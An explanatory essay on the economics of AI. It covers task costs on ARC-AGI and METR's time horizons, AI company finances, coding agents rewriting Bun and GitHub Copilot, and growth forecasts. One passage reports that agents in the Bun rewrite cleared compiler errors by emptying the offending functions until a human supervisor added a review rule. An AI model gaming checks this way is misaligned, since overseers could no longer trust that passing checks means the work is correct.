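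A company can also cut prices by accepting a loss, so falling prices don't prove that costs are falling. Contests with fixed hardware are better evidence. The released version of o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from March 2025. That year's contest winner solved 24% of the puzzles at about $0.20 each, by ARC Prize's figures. In December 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 87% from twelve hours on four modest processors, with no internet connection. If each processor rents for $1 an hour, the run cost $48, or $0.40 per puzzle for a set of 120. The best entry scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

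Frieder's system used a freely available language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. To fit it on such small machines, he removed some of its specialized parts and stored many of the remaining parameters in three bits each. A smaller model predicted the next few tokens so that the large one could check several at once, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Techniques like these reduce the computing a task takes. The $48 excludes what the Chinese developer spent training the original model.

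### New abilities are still expensive

An existing AI ability can get cheaper every month while the newest ability costs more than ever. Buyers who want last year's quality then pay less, but those who always want the best model may pay more. People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often thinking of different buyers.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, shows how expensive a new ability can be. It consists of small computer games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Opus 4.8 scored about 1.5% on it for roughly $10,000. GPT-6 Astra did far better that September, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes:

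| Software around the model | Reasoning setting | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| OpenAI's own | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |

With the standard software, the model cost less when it reasoned more, presumably because it wasted fewer moves. OpenAI's software let the model keep its reasoning between moves, whereas the standard software kept only the notes it wrote. Keeping the reasoning halved the number of tokens used on games that the model solved with both.

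In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's software and 70.3% with the standard version. Astra usually needed fewer moves than people did, but people were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. Before bonuses, $18,817 would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

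The Artificial Analysis index has a similar jump in cost at the top. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 65 points, but *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, and *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3* (TecStudio, 2026) puts its cost at about $4 per task. Fable's three-point lead therefore comes at more than six times the cost per task. Few customers need to pay for the extra points, because Fable also scores 62 on a lower setting (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

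*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of Fable's tokens by 20% when it launched version 5.2. But the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model that uses twice as many tokens at a 20% discount costs 60% more per task.

Even at $26.54, running AI on a task is cheap if the task would take a professional half a day. Whether new AI abilities are expensive compared with people therefore depends on how long people take to do the same work.

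### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can do. It takes a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then runs a model on all of them and fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. A task of length h has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of two hours and k = 1, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

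The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. The best models' horizons grew from a few seconds in 2019 to a few hours by late 2025. Many people extrapolate this trend to predict when AI will be able to do a week's or a year's work.

### Are hourly costs rising?

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that these predictions leave out cost. Over the same seven years, models had become about 4,000 times larger and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If each year's best model does tasks three times as long for three times the cost, AI stays as competitive with people as it was before. If cost grows faster than task length, the trend shows what is possible rather than what is practical, as Formula 1 racing does in Ord's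 comparison.

He looked at a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as METR raises the limit on spending per task. For a human engineer at $120 an hour, the line is straight, since eight hours of work cost about eight times as much as one. An AI model's curve rises quickly and then flattens, as more spending stops helping. Ord divided the spending limit by the horizon at various points on the curves to get an hourly cost:

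| Model | Point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Where it starts to flatten out | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest | $40 |
| o3 | Full 1.5-hour horizon | $350 |

The range from $0.40 to $350 does not show costs rising over time, since Grok 4 came out after o3. Ord's case for rising costs is that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, both at their cheapest points and where their curves flattened. He calls this moderate evidence, and warns that METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the price of an older one, o1. That could matter a great deal, because o1 cost $60 per million output tokens and GPT-5 cost $10.

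A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. For each model, it divided the token cost of completed tasks near the model's time horizon by what a person would have charged for them. The ratio was about 3%, with no upward trend as models improved. Even when spending was capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

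The two analyses give very different costs for GPT-5. In one, its successful runs on tasks that take a person one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, or $0.86 per hour of human work for a 90-minute task. By Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range, or more than $6.67 per hour for a task of the same length.

The figures differ because Ord's is a spending limit, and most runs cost much less. Suppose GPT-5 tries ten tasks with a limit of $10 each. Nine cost $1.29, and a much longer one uses the full $10. The average cost is $2.16, but the chart plots the result at $10. The long task affects the horizon because METR fits its curve to all the tasks together, so a success on an eight-hour task also moves the 50% point. Above a $10 limit, most of the further growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks of four to sixteen hours. Ord's method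 in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

The reply is right about this, since customers pay for the tokens they use, not the limit they set. A person charging $120 an hour would charge $180 for the ninety-minute task, so even a $10 bill would be less than 6% of the human cost. Ord's most alarming figures come from the flat part of the curve, where a little more ability takes a lot more spending. They are a poor guide to what a typical task costs, though they are a reasonable warning about pushing a model to its limit.

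The 3% figure is uncertain too, partly because it counts only successful runs. If failures cost as much as successes and half the runs fail, the ratio doubles to 6%, and some of OpenAI's reasoning models were expensive to run on tasks they failed. Models probably also succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would hide the cost of the harder ones. METR's records don't separate input tokens from output tokens, which have different prices, so the reply's estimate is based on an assumed even split. METR also ran its models in different software, which could affect their costs. But these problems would have to get steadily worse with each new model to hide a rising trend.

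Ord used fewer and older models, so he had less evidence for a trend in either direction. Both analyses leave out the cost of human checking. In the earlier example of a $100 task, the AI's attempt also cost 3% of the person's fee, but checking and failures brought the total to $46.

METR's data suggest that most new abilities are cheap compared with people almost as soon as they appear. ARC-AGI-3 is an exception, as was o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Early humanlike AI could be another, particularly if a company first reaches that level by spending as freely as OpenAI did in December 2024. In the earlier example, a system does a task for $10,000 that a person does for $100. Its price would match the person's in just under two years if it fell twelvefold per year, and in about nine months if it fell 390-fold per year. Both rates come from puzzles and may not hold for whole jobs, but the wait would probably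 be much shorter than the decades solar power took.

### Do the prices cover the costs?

British Airways could run Concorde at a profit because taxpayers had paid for the aircraft. Investors may be subsidizing AI customers in a similar way. If so, prices could rise once the investors want their money back.

The two largest AI start-ups reported very different results for the third quarter of 2026:

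| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied operating costs | $17.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | $2.09 |

The Anthropic figures are from Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and the OpenAI figures are from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure, which usually means it leaves out some expenses, such as pay in shares. Anthropic also counts sales through partners in full, which raises both its revenue and its costs compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, unrelated to running models.

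These totals include both serving and development costs. Serving costs cover the computing used to answer customers' requests and grow with every request. Development costs cover researchers, experiments and training, and would be the same even if nobody used the finished model.

Anthropic's prices almost certainly cover its serving costs, because its total costs exceeded its revenue by only $0.6 billion, and it plainly spent far more than that on development, sales and offices.

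The same reasoning applies to OpenAI only if more than half of its costs are for something other than serving, which is likely but less certain. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including only about $2 billion on serving, while its revenue was $3.7 billion. Serving's share of the total has probably grown since then. But serving costs also cover hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free, so paying customers could be profitable even if serving as a whole were not.

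Even if revenue covers costs on average, some customers may pay less than they cost to serve. OpenAI includes GPT-6.2 Astra in a plan that costs $20 a month. Tasks like those in the Artificial Analysis index cost about $4 each at list prices, so a subscriber would use $20 worth of computing after five of them.

Development costs are harder to recover because models go out of date quickly. Concorde flew for 27 years on one design, whereas a much cheaper model matched GPT-6 Astra within about 11 weeks. An AI company that stopped developing new models would save a lot of money but soon lose its customers, so development is almost a running cost.

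Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that a company can lose more money every year even if each of its models makes a profit. In his illustration, a model costs $100 million to train in one year and brings in $200 million the next. In that second year the company also spends $1 billion training a successor, so it reports a loss of $800 million. The successor brings in $2 billion in the third year, but the next model costs $10 billion to train, and the loss grows to $8 billion. The illustration leaves out serving costs and depends on revenue growing as fast as training costs. If the $10 billion model brings in only $5 billion, the company never recovers the rest of what it spent on training.

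Both companies are betting heavily that revenue will keep growing. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, or slightly less than three years' worth if revenue doubled every year. Doubling in a year is plausible, since revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, but that growth was much slower than in the quarter before.

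OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

The International Energy Agency expects about $4 trillion of investment related to data centers across the industry by 2030, Asianet Newsable reports. Long contracts make the cost of running AI fixed. A company that has promised to pay for a data center owes the money whether or not customers use it, so low demand would raise the cost of each task, much as low flying hours raised the cost of each Concorde flight.

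Higher prices would not change most comparisons with human labor. To cover all its operating costs from the same sales, Anthropic would have had to raise its prices by about 3% and OpenAI by about 109%. Even with the larger increase, AI that costs 3% as much as a person would cost only about 6% as much. That increase would matter more for abilities where AI already costs nearly as much as a person, and for free services, which might shrink or disappear.

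Investors could still lose a lot of money while the technology stays cheap to use. Iridium's new owners bought its satellites for a tiny fraction of their original cost, and somebody might buy a bankrupt AI company's data centers on similar terms. The buyer would have to use the data centers quickly, though, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones arrive.

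## AI agents in companies

An AI agent is a model that works through a task largely by itself, running programs, reading the results and trying again for minutes or hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that even at OpenAI, the ChatGPT chatbot remained the default AI tool for work during the first few months after the release of Codex, the company's coding agent. Agents have since taken on much longer jobs, but how much they save depends heavily on how easily someone can check the result.

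### Two rewrites

Some of the clearest successes are rewrites of existing software. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's program code, used AI to help move the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust, a programming language that prevents many kinds of crash. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026). In GitHub's own account, Toub describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents (*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026). Toub estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two (quoted in Downie, *Making the migration affordable*, 2026).

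If a developer costs $250,000 a year, the engineer's 14.5 weeks cost about $70,000 and the whole rewrite cost about $190,000. Five developers would have cost $1.25 million for one year's work, so the cost ratio was about 0.15, or half that if they had needed two years. These figures leave out the time other people spent reviewing the changes.

The second rewrite was of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to convert 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. At the same assumed pay, Claude and his own time together cost about 23% of what the engineers would have cost.

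Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a reason to present the result favorably. But the new version is in use. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The saving overstates the economic gain, because nobody was going to pay people to do the rewrite. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep the old code and keep fixing its bugs. Rewriting it by hand would also have stopped his team from adding features for a year, which may have deterred them more than the salaries did.

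### Why the rewrites were easy to check

Sumner's process for Bun had five main steps:

1. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old language should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers up as a guide.
2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies were running.
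4. The compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, found about 16,000 errors, and the agents fixed them.
5. The agents worked through the failing tests until every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

The new version of Bun was correct if it behaved the same way as the old one. Its developers had already written tests that make more than a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they ran on the new version without changes.

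Human checking would have cost more than twice the AI bill. Reading the million new lines at 300 lines an hour would take a person about 3,400 hours, which comes to around $400,000 at $120 an hour.

A person still had to supervise the agents. At one point they got rid of compiler errors by emptying the functions that caused them. Sumner added a rule that the reviewing agents must reject suspicious workarounds, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

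Nineteen known bugs got past every check, and Sumner's team fixed them later. One came from a line of code that both checked an assumption and did necessary work. Rust leaves such checks out of the finished product, so the work happened only in the version developers use for debugging. The 11 days ended when Sumner merged the new code into the main project. The new version of Bun was still a preview eight weeks and 11 rounds of security review later.

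GitHub made the change more slowly, in 128 pieces, with old and new code working together, and kept releasing updates throughout. Microsoft made a similar switch for Copilot Cowork, another of its AI products, while customers were using it (Jaloza, 2026, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*).

Most work has no earlier version to compare with, and even in software, passing the tests isn't always enough. In a small 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed the projects' own tests on 38% of tasks. Reviewers would not have accepted any of that code without changes, because it lacked documentation or new tests, or was hard to maintain. Newer models write better code, but tests still catch only the problems that someone thought to test for.

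### OpenAI's own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports data on how the company's researchers use agents. In October 2026, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The March figure was 23%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

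The agents' success rate depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to customers.

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can save a lot of time or hardly any. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, explaining it to an agent takes 10 minutes, and checking the result takes 30 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task alone.

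| Success rate | Where OpenAI reported it | Researcher's average time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Two- to four-hour tasks, March | 179 minutes | 1% |
| 25% | Code that serves models | 175 minutes | 3% |
| 46% | Two- to four-hour tasks, October | 137 minutes | 24% |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 78 minutes | 57% |

Under these assumptions, delegating saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 22% of the time (40 minutes divided by 180). Agents were barely worth using in March but saved about a quarter of the time by October. A researcher who needed 90 minutes to check the result would need a 56% success rate to break even, so using an agent would still have wasted time in October.

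Researchers also choose what to delegate. Their mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks suit an agent. The success rates in the company's earlier data, from September, excluded uncertain outcomes. The Rundown AI noted at the time that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in that data had needed human help.

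The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000. Usage had recently been doubling about once a month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). OpenAI pays only its own computing costs, but another company would have to pay something like the list price.

In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 per working day, a team of ten without agents costs $40,000 a day. Six researchers who each use $2,400 of AI a day cost $38,400. This suggests that, at list prices, the agents would be worth roughly what they cost, even to some of the people best placed to use them. The result depends on the assumed salary and on people judging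 their own productivity correctly.

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings used to calculate this share, so the figure may be less reliable than a count by people.

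OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", careless output that someone else has to clean up. More than two-thirds of the researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, so checking the output could easily take up much of their day.

### Best performance and dependable performance

A company that wants a faster algorithm can let an AI agent try a hundred times and keep the one version that works, so only the agent's best attempt matters. Paying invoices, like running driverless taxis, depends on how well the system performs at its worst. Most AI tests measure something closer to best-case performance.

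Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tried to measure the floor. Their test has 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. They scored 18 models in several ways:

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right answers on a single try | 96% to 98% |
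| Groups solved at least once in repeated tries | 100% |
| Groups solved consistently, across versions and repeated tries | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The least reliable model solved nearly every group at least once but solved only 19% of groups consistently. A demonstration of that model could look almost as good as a demonstration of the best model.

Small error rates compound when an agent has to do many easy things in a row. If a job has 20 steps and each goes right 97% of the time, the whole job goes right only 54% of the time, compared with 98% if each step goes right 99.9% of the time. Real agents do better than this when they notice their mistakes and go back to fix them, as the Bun agents did whenever a test failed, but worse when they get no sign that a step went wrong.

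The test probably understates how dependable models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. A company could therefore trust an agent with typed invoices well before photographed ones.

### Who checks the work?

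When agents aren't dependable enough to work unchecked, somebody has to pay for the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* sorts work by whether AI can do it cheaply and whether people can afford to verify it. The paper's four categories are easier to follow with examples, which are not from the paper:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap for AI to do | Rewriting a program that has thorough tests | Managing a long project whose mistakes surface years later |
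| Hard for AI to do | Repairing a leaking roof | Winning the trust of a nervous client |

The paper argues that the first AI products to catch on were those whose results people could check quickly. A person can judge a chatbot's answer, a generated image or a short piece of code in seconds. The paper predicts that firms will release the output of longer tasks without checking it.

The paper warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because similar models tend to miss the same mistakes. Bun is a partial counterexample. Its reviewing agents were also copies of Claude, and they found serious bugs, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner gave them only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and told them to assume it was wrong. But he also had a compiler and a million checks that did not depend on Claude's judgment, and an agent reviewing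 a legal strategy has no comparable safeguards.

The paper also predicts a shortage of people who can check agents' work. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, and if agents take over that work, fewer people will become experts. The paper calls this the missing junior loop. The shortage could take a decade or more to appear, since today's experts will keep working for some time.

These conclusions come from a theoretical model rather than measurements, and the model ties the cost of checking closely to human time. Bun's tests show that a company can move much of the checking to computers if it invests in tests first, which makes the tests a complement to agents. Companies that have good tests and records can use agents now, and others need to build them first.

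Some checking also happens only after the work is released. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians could find those errors quickly because the manuscripts contained the full arguments. A bad hiring decision or a flawed marketing plan is much harder to trace.

### Trials with workers

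People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, the nonprofit METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

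METR's first trial measured the slowdown in early 2025, when AI tools were much weaker. Later that year, METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a range of 15% less to 9% more.

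METR warned in February 2026 that these figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because METR might have told them to do those tasks without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%, but if the programmer keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures a saving of zero. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve, which is one reason there is so little good evidence about the newest agents.

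Larger studies tested simpler tools. At Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, researchers randomly chose some of 4,867 programmers to get an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, although the margin of error was wide. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With it, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained little.

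METR's first trial fits this pattern because its programmers were experts on their own code and had the least to learn from an assistant. Experts can describe a task precisely and spot a bad result quickly, so an agent that does the whole job might help them more.

### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI took a more direct approach with their Remote Labor Index. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, building plans and video games. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted the result.

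In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved so much since then that this score no longer indicates what they can do, but the project prices can still be used to estimate how often an agent must succeed to save money. Suppose a client gives each project to an agent first, spends an hour checking the result at $50, and hires a freelancer for $630 if it isn't good enough. Ignoring the cost of the AI, this saves money when the agent succeeds more than about 8% of the time ($50 / $630). An agent that fails nine times out of ten could therefore be worth trying, as long as the client can recognize a bad animation within the hour. If checking takes five hours, the agent has to succeed about 40% of the time.

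Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most office work, because the client has already written down what they want and collected the files. In an employee's tasks, those steps are often much of the work.

### What companies report

Surveys disagree widely about how many companies use AI. A little under a fifth of American firms said they did in the Census Bureau's survey at the start of 2026. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which economists published that February, around 70% of firms did. The Census survey counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, and small firms use AI less. The wording also matters, since the Census figure jumped when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function rather than only in the production of goods and services.

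Neither figure measures how much work AI does, because a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs agents all day. In the executives' survey, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Those answers mostly reflect the use of chatbots, since the agents that rewrote Bun and Copilot's software arrived later. Executives may also be no better than programmers at judging AI's effect.

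A small average gain can include very large gains in a few places. If 5% of a firm's work gets done in half the time and the rest doesn't change, the firm saves 2.5% of its hours. It might not notice, particularly if employees use the extra time for work that doesn't increase sales.

### Hiring

The best-known evidence that AI affects hiring concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs between late 2022 and mid-2025. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. If AI is the cause, the missing junior loop may already have begun.

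The decline may also have causes other than AI. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The payroll study compares workers within the same firm, so a general hiring freeze at one company wouldn't produce its result. But it can't rule out that a firm short of money cuts junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. The decline also began when AI could do very little programming without help, so AI is less likely to have caused all of it.

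Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked a survey of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects of more than about 2% up to 2024. Unlike the American payroll records, their data show who used a chatbot. But the data end before agents became useful, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones.

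Falling employment is also a poor measure of how much AI can do. Bun's rewrite replaced nobody, because the three engineers it would have required were never going to work on it. Companies that use agents mainly for work they would otherwise skip could produce more without changing their headcount.

### National productivity

American output per hour grew by more than 2% in 2025, compared with an average of about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Growth was also above 2% in 2024, when hardly any companies used agents, so the faster growth may not be due to AI. Figures for the last months of 2026 will not appear until 2027, and statisticians often revise such figures substantially.

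Even a real productivity gain from AI would be hard to see in national data. If people use AI for 10% of their working hours and get that work done in 20% less time, the country saves 2% of its hours. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

Some of AI's effects on economic figures have little to do with how well it works. Building data centers adds to output whether or not their customers get anything useful done. If firms stop hiring inexperienced workers, average output per hour can rise simply because the remaining workers are more experienced. But firms reorganizing around agents may look less productive for a while, as the J-curve predicts.

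National figures therefore can't yet show whether agents are helping. Records from individual companies would be more useful, as they were for electric motors, particularly if they showed how much work each company gives to agents and how much time its staff spend checking it. OpenAI's data come closest, but they cover only one company, which makes the agents, pays less than list price for them and employs people who are exceptionally good at using them.

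## Arguments over whether early humanlike AI would transform the economy or stall

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, throughout the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. Forecasts of AI's effect on that rate range from almost none to a doubling of the economy every year. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several forecasts from people close to the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas are also optimistic about AI's abilities, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is more reasonable.

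The disagreement is therefore mostly about what would hold the economy back once AI could do most work, and only partly about how capable AI will get.

### Bottleneck tasks

Suppose AI makes a share s of the work in some job k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole task can get. If AI makes half the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times.

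| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI does half the work ten times faster, speeding up that half further adds little, because the tasks that stay slow, called bottleneck tasks, limit total output however cheap the other work becomes. Extending AI to more of the work helps much more.

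In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) gives radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job includes a lot besides reading scans.

Physical work is the most obvious bottleneck for early humanlike AI. A system that can run an accounts department still needs a robot to fix a roof. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that if machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep a share of national income however cheap cognitive work becomes. In Bara's numerical example, computers take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. But the 92-year figure seems to come from a unit error, because Bara puts the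 world's AI computing in 2025 at about 10^22 operations per second, then enters it in the example as 10^22 operations per year. With the units corrected, the wait for physical work is about six years. The example covers only half a million workers, so neither number is a forecast, and building the robots may take longer than getting the computing power to run them.

Regulators and organizations can be bottlenecks too. California closed its freeways to Waymo over a rare kind of mistake, and American manufacturers took about forty years to redesign their factories around electric motors. Even if an AI costs a tenth as much as a person, a planning inquiry or a union negotiation won't get shorter unless the people involved change how they run it.

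### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy.
2. Within ten years, firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
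3. AI would reduce the labor cost of these tasks by about 27%. Labor is a little over half of their total cost, so the total would fall by about 14.4%.
4. 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, so total factor productivity would rise by 0.66% over the whole decade.

That is less than 0.07% a year. The multiplication is standard (economists call it Hulten's theorem), and most objections concern the inputs. The 20% came from ratings of what 2023 chatbots could do. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a firm might have to pay for a custom system to automate a single task. One language model can do thousands of tasks. The 27% came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people with their work. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel redid the calculation with different inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

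For early humanlike AI, all three inputs would be much higher. If firms used it for 40% of tasks and halved the total cost of those tasks, the same multiplication would give 20%, or about 1.8% a year for a decade. That would nearly double the usual growth rate but leave it far below 30% a year. These cost savings would also happen only once. For growth to stay high, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks or speed up invention, and Acemoglu's calculation leaves both out.

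### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, allow for both transformation and a stall. They treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to get done, and call the slow ones weak links. Their model depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ at 0.3. If σ were 0, extra output of one task would be useless without more of the others. If it were 1 or higher, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited.

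If AI did a share s of the economy's work in unlimited quantities at no cost, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is the same as the speed-up formula with an infinitely fast AI.

| What AI does free and without limit | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of output) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
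| Half of all paid labor (a third of output) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The history of computing makes a gain of 19% from unlimited free office work more plausible than it sounds. The chips in a phone have about 100 million times as many transistors as those of the early 1970s, as Jones points out, yet income per person still grew by about 2% a year. As computing got cheaper, people used far more of it but didn't spend a much larger share of their income on it.

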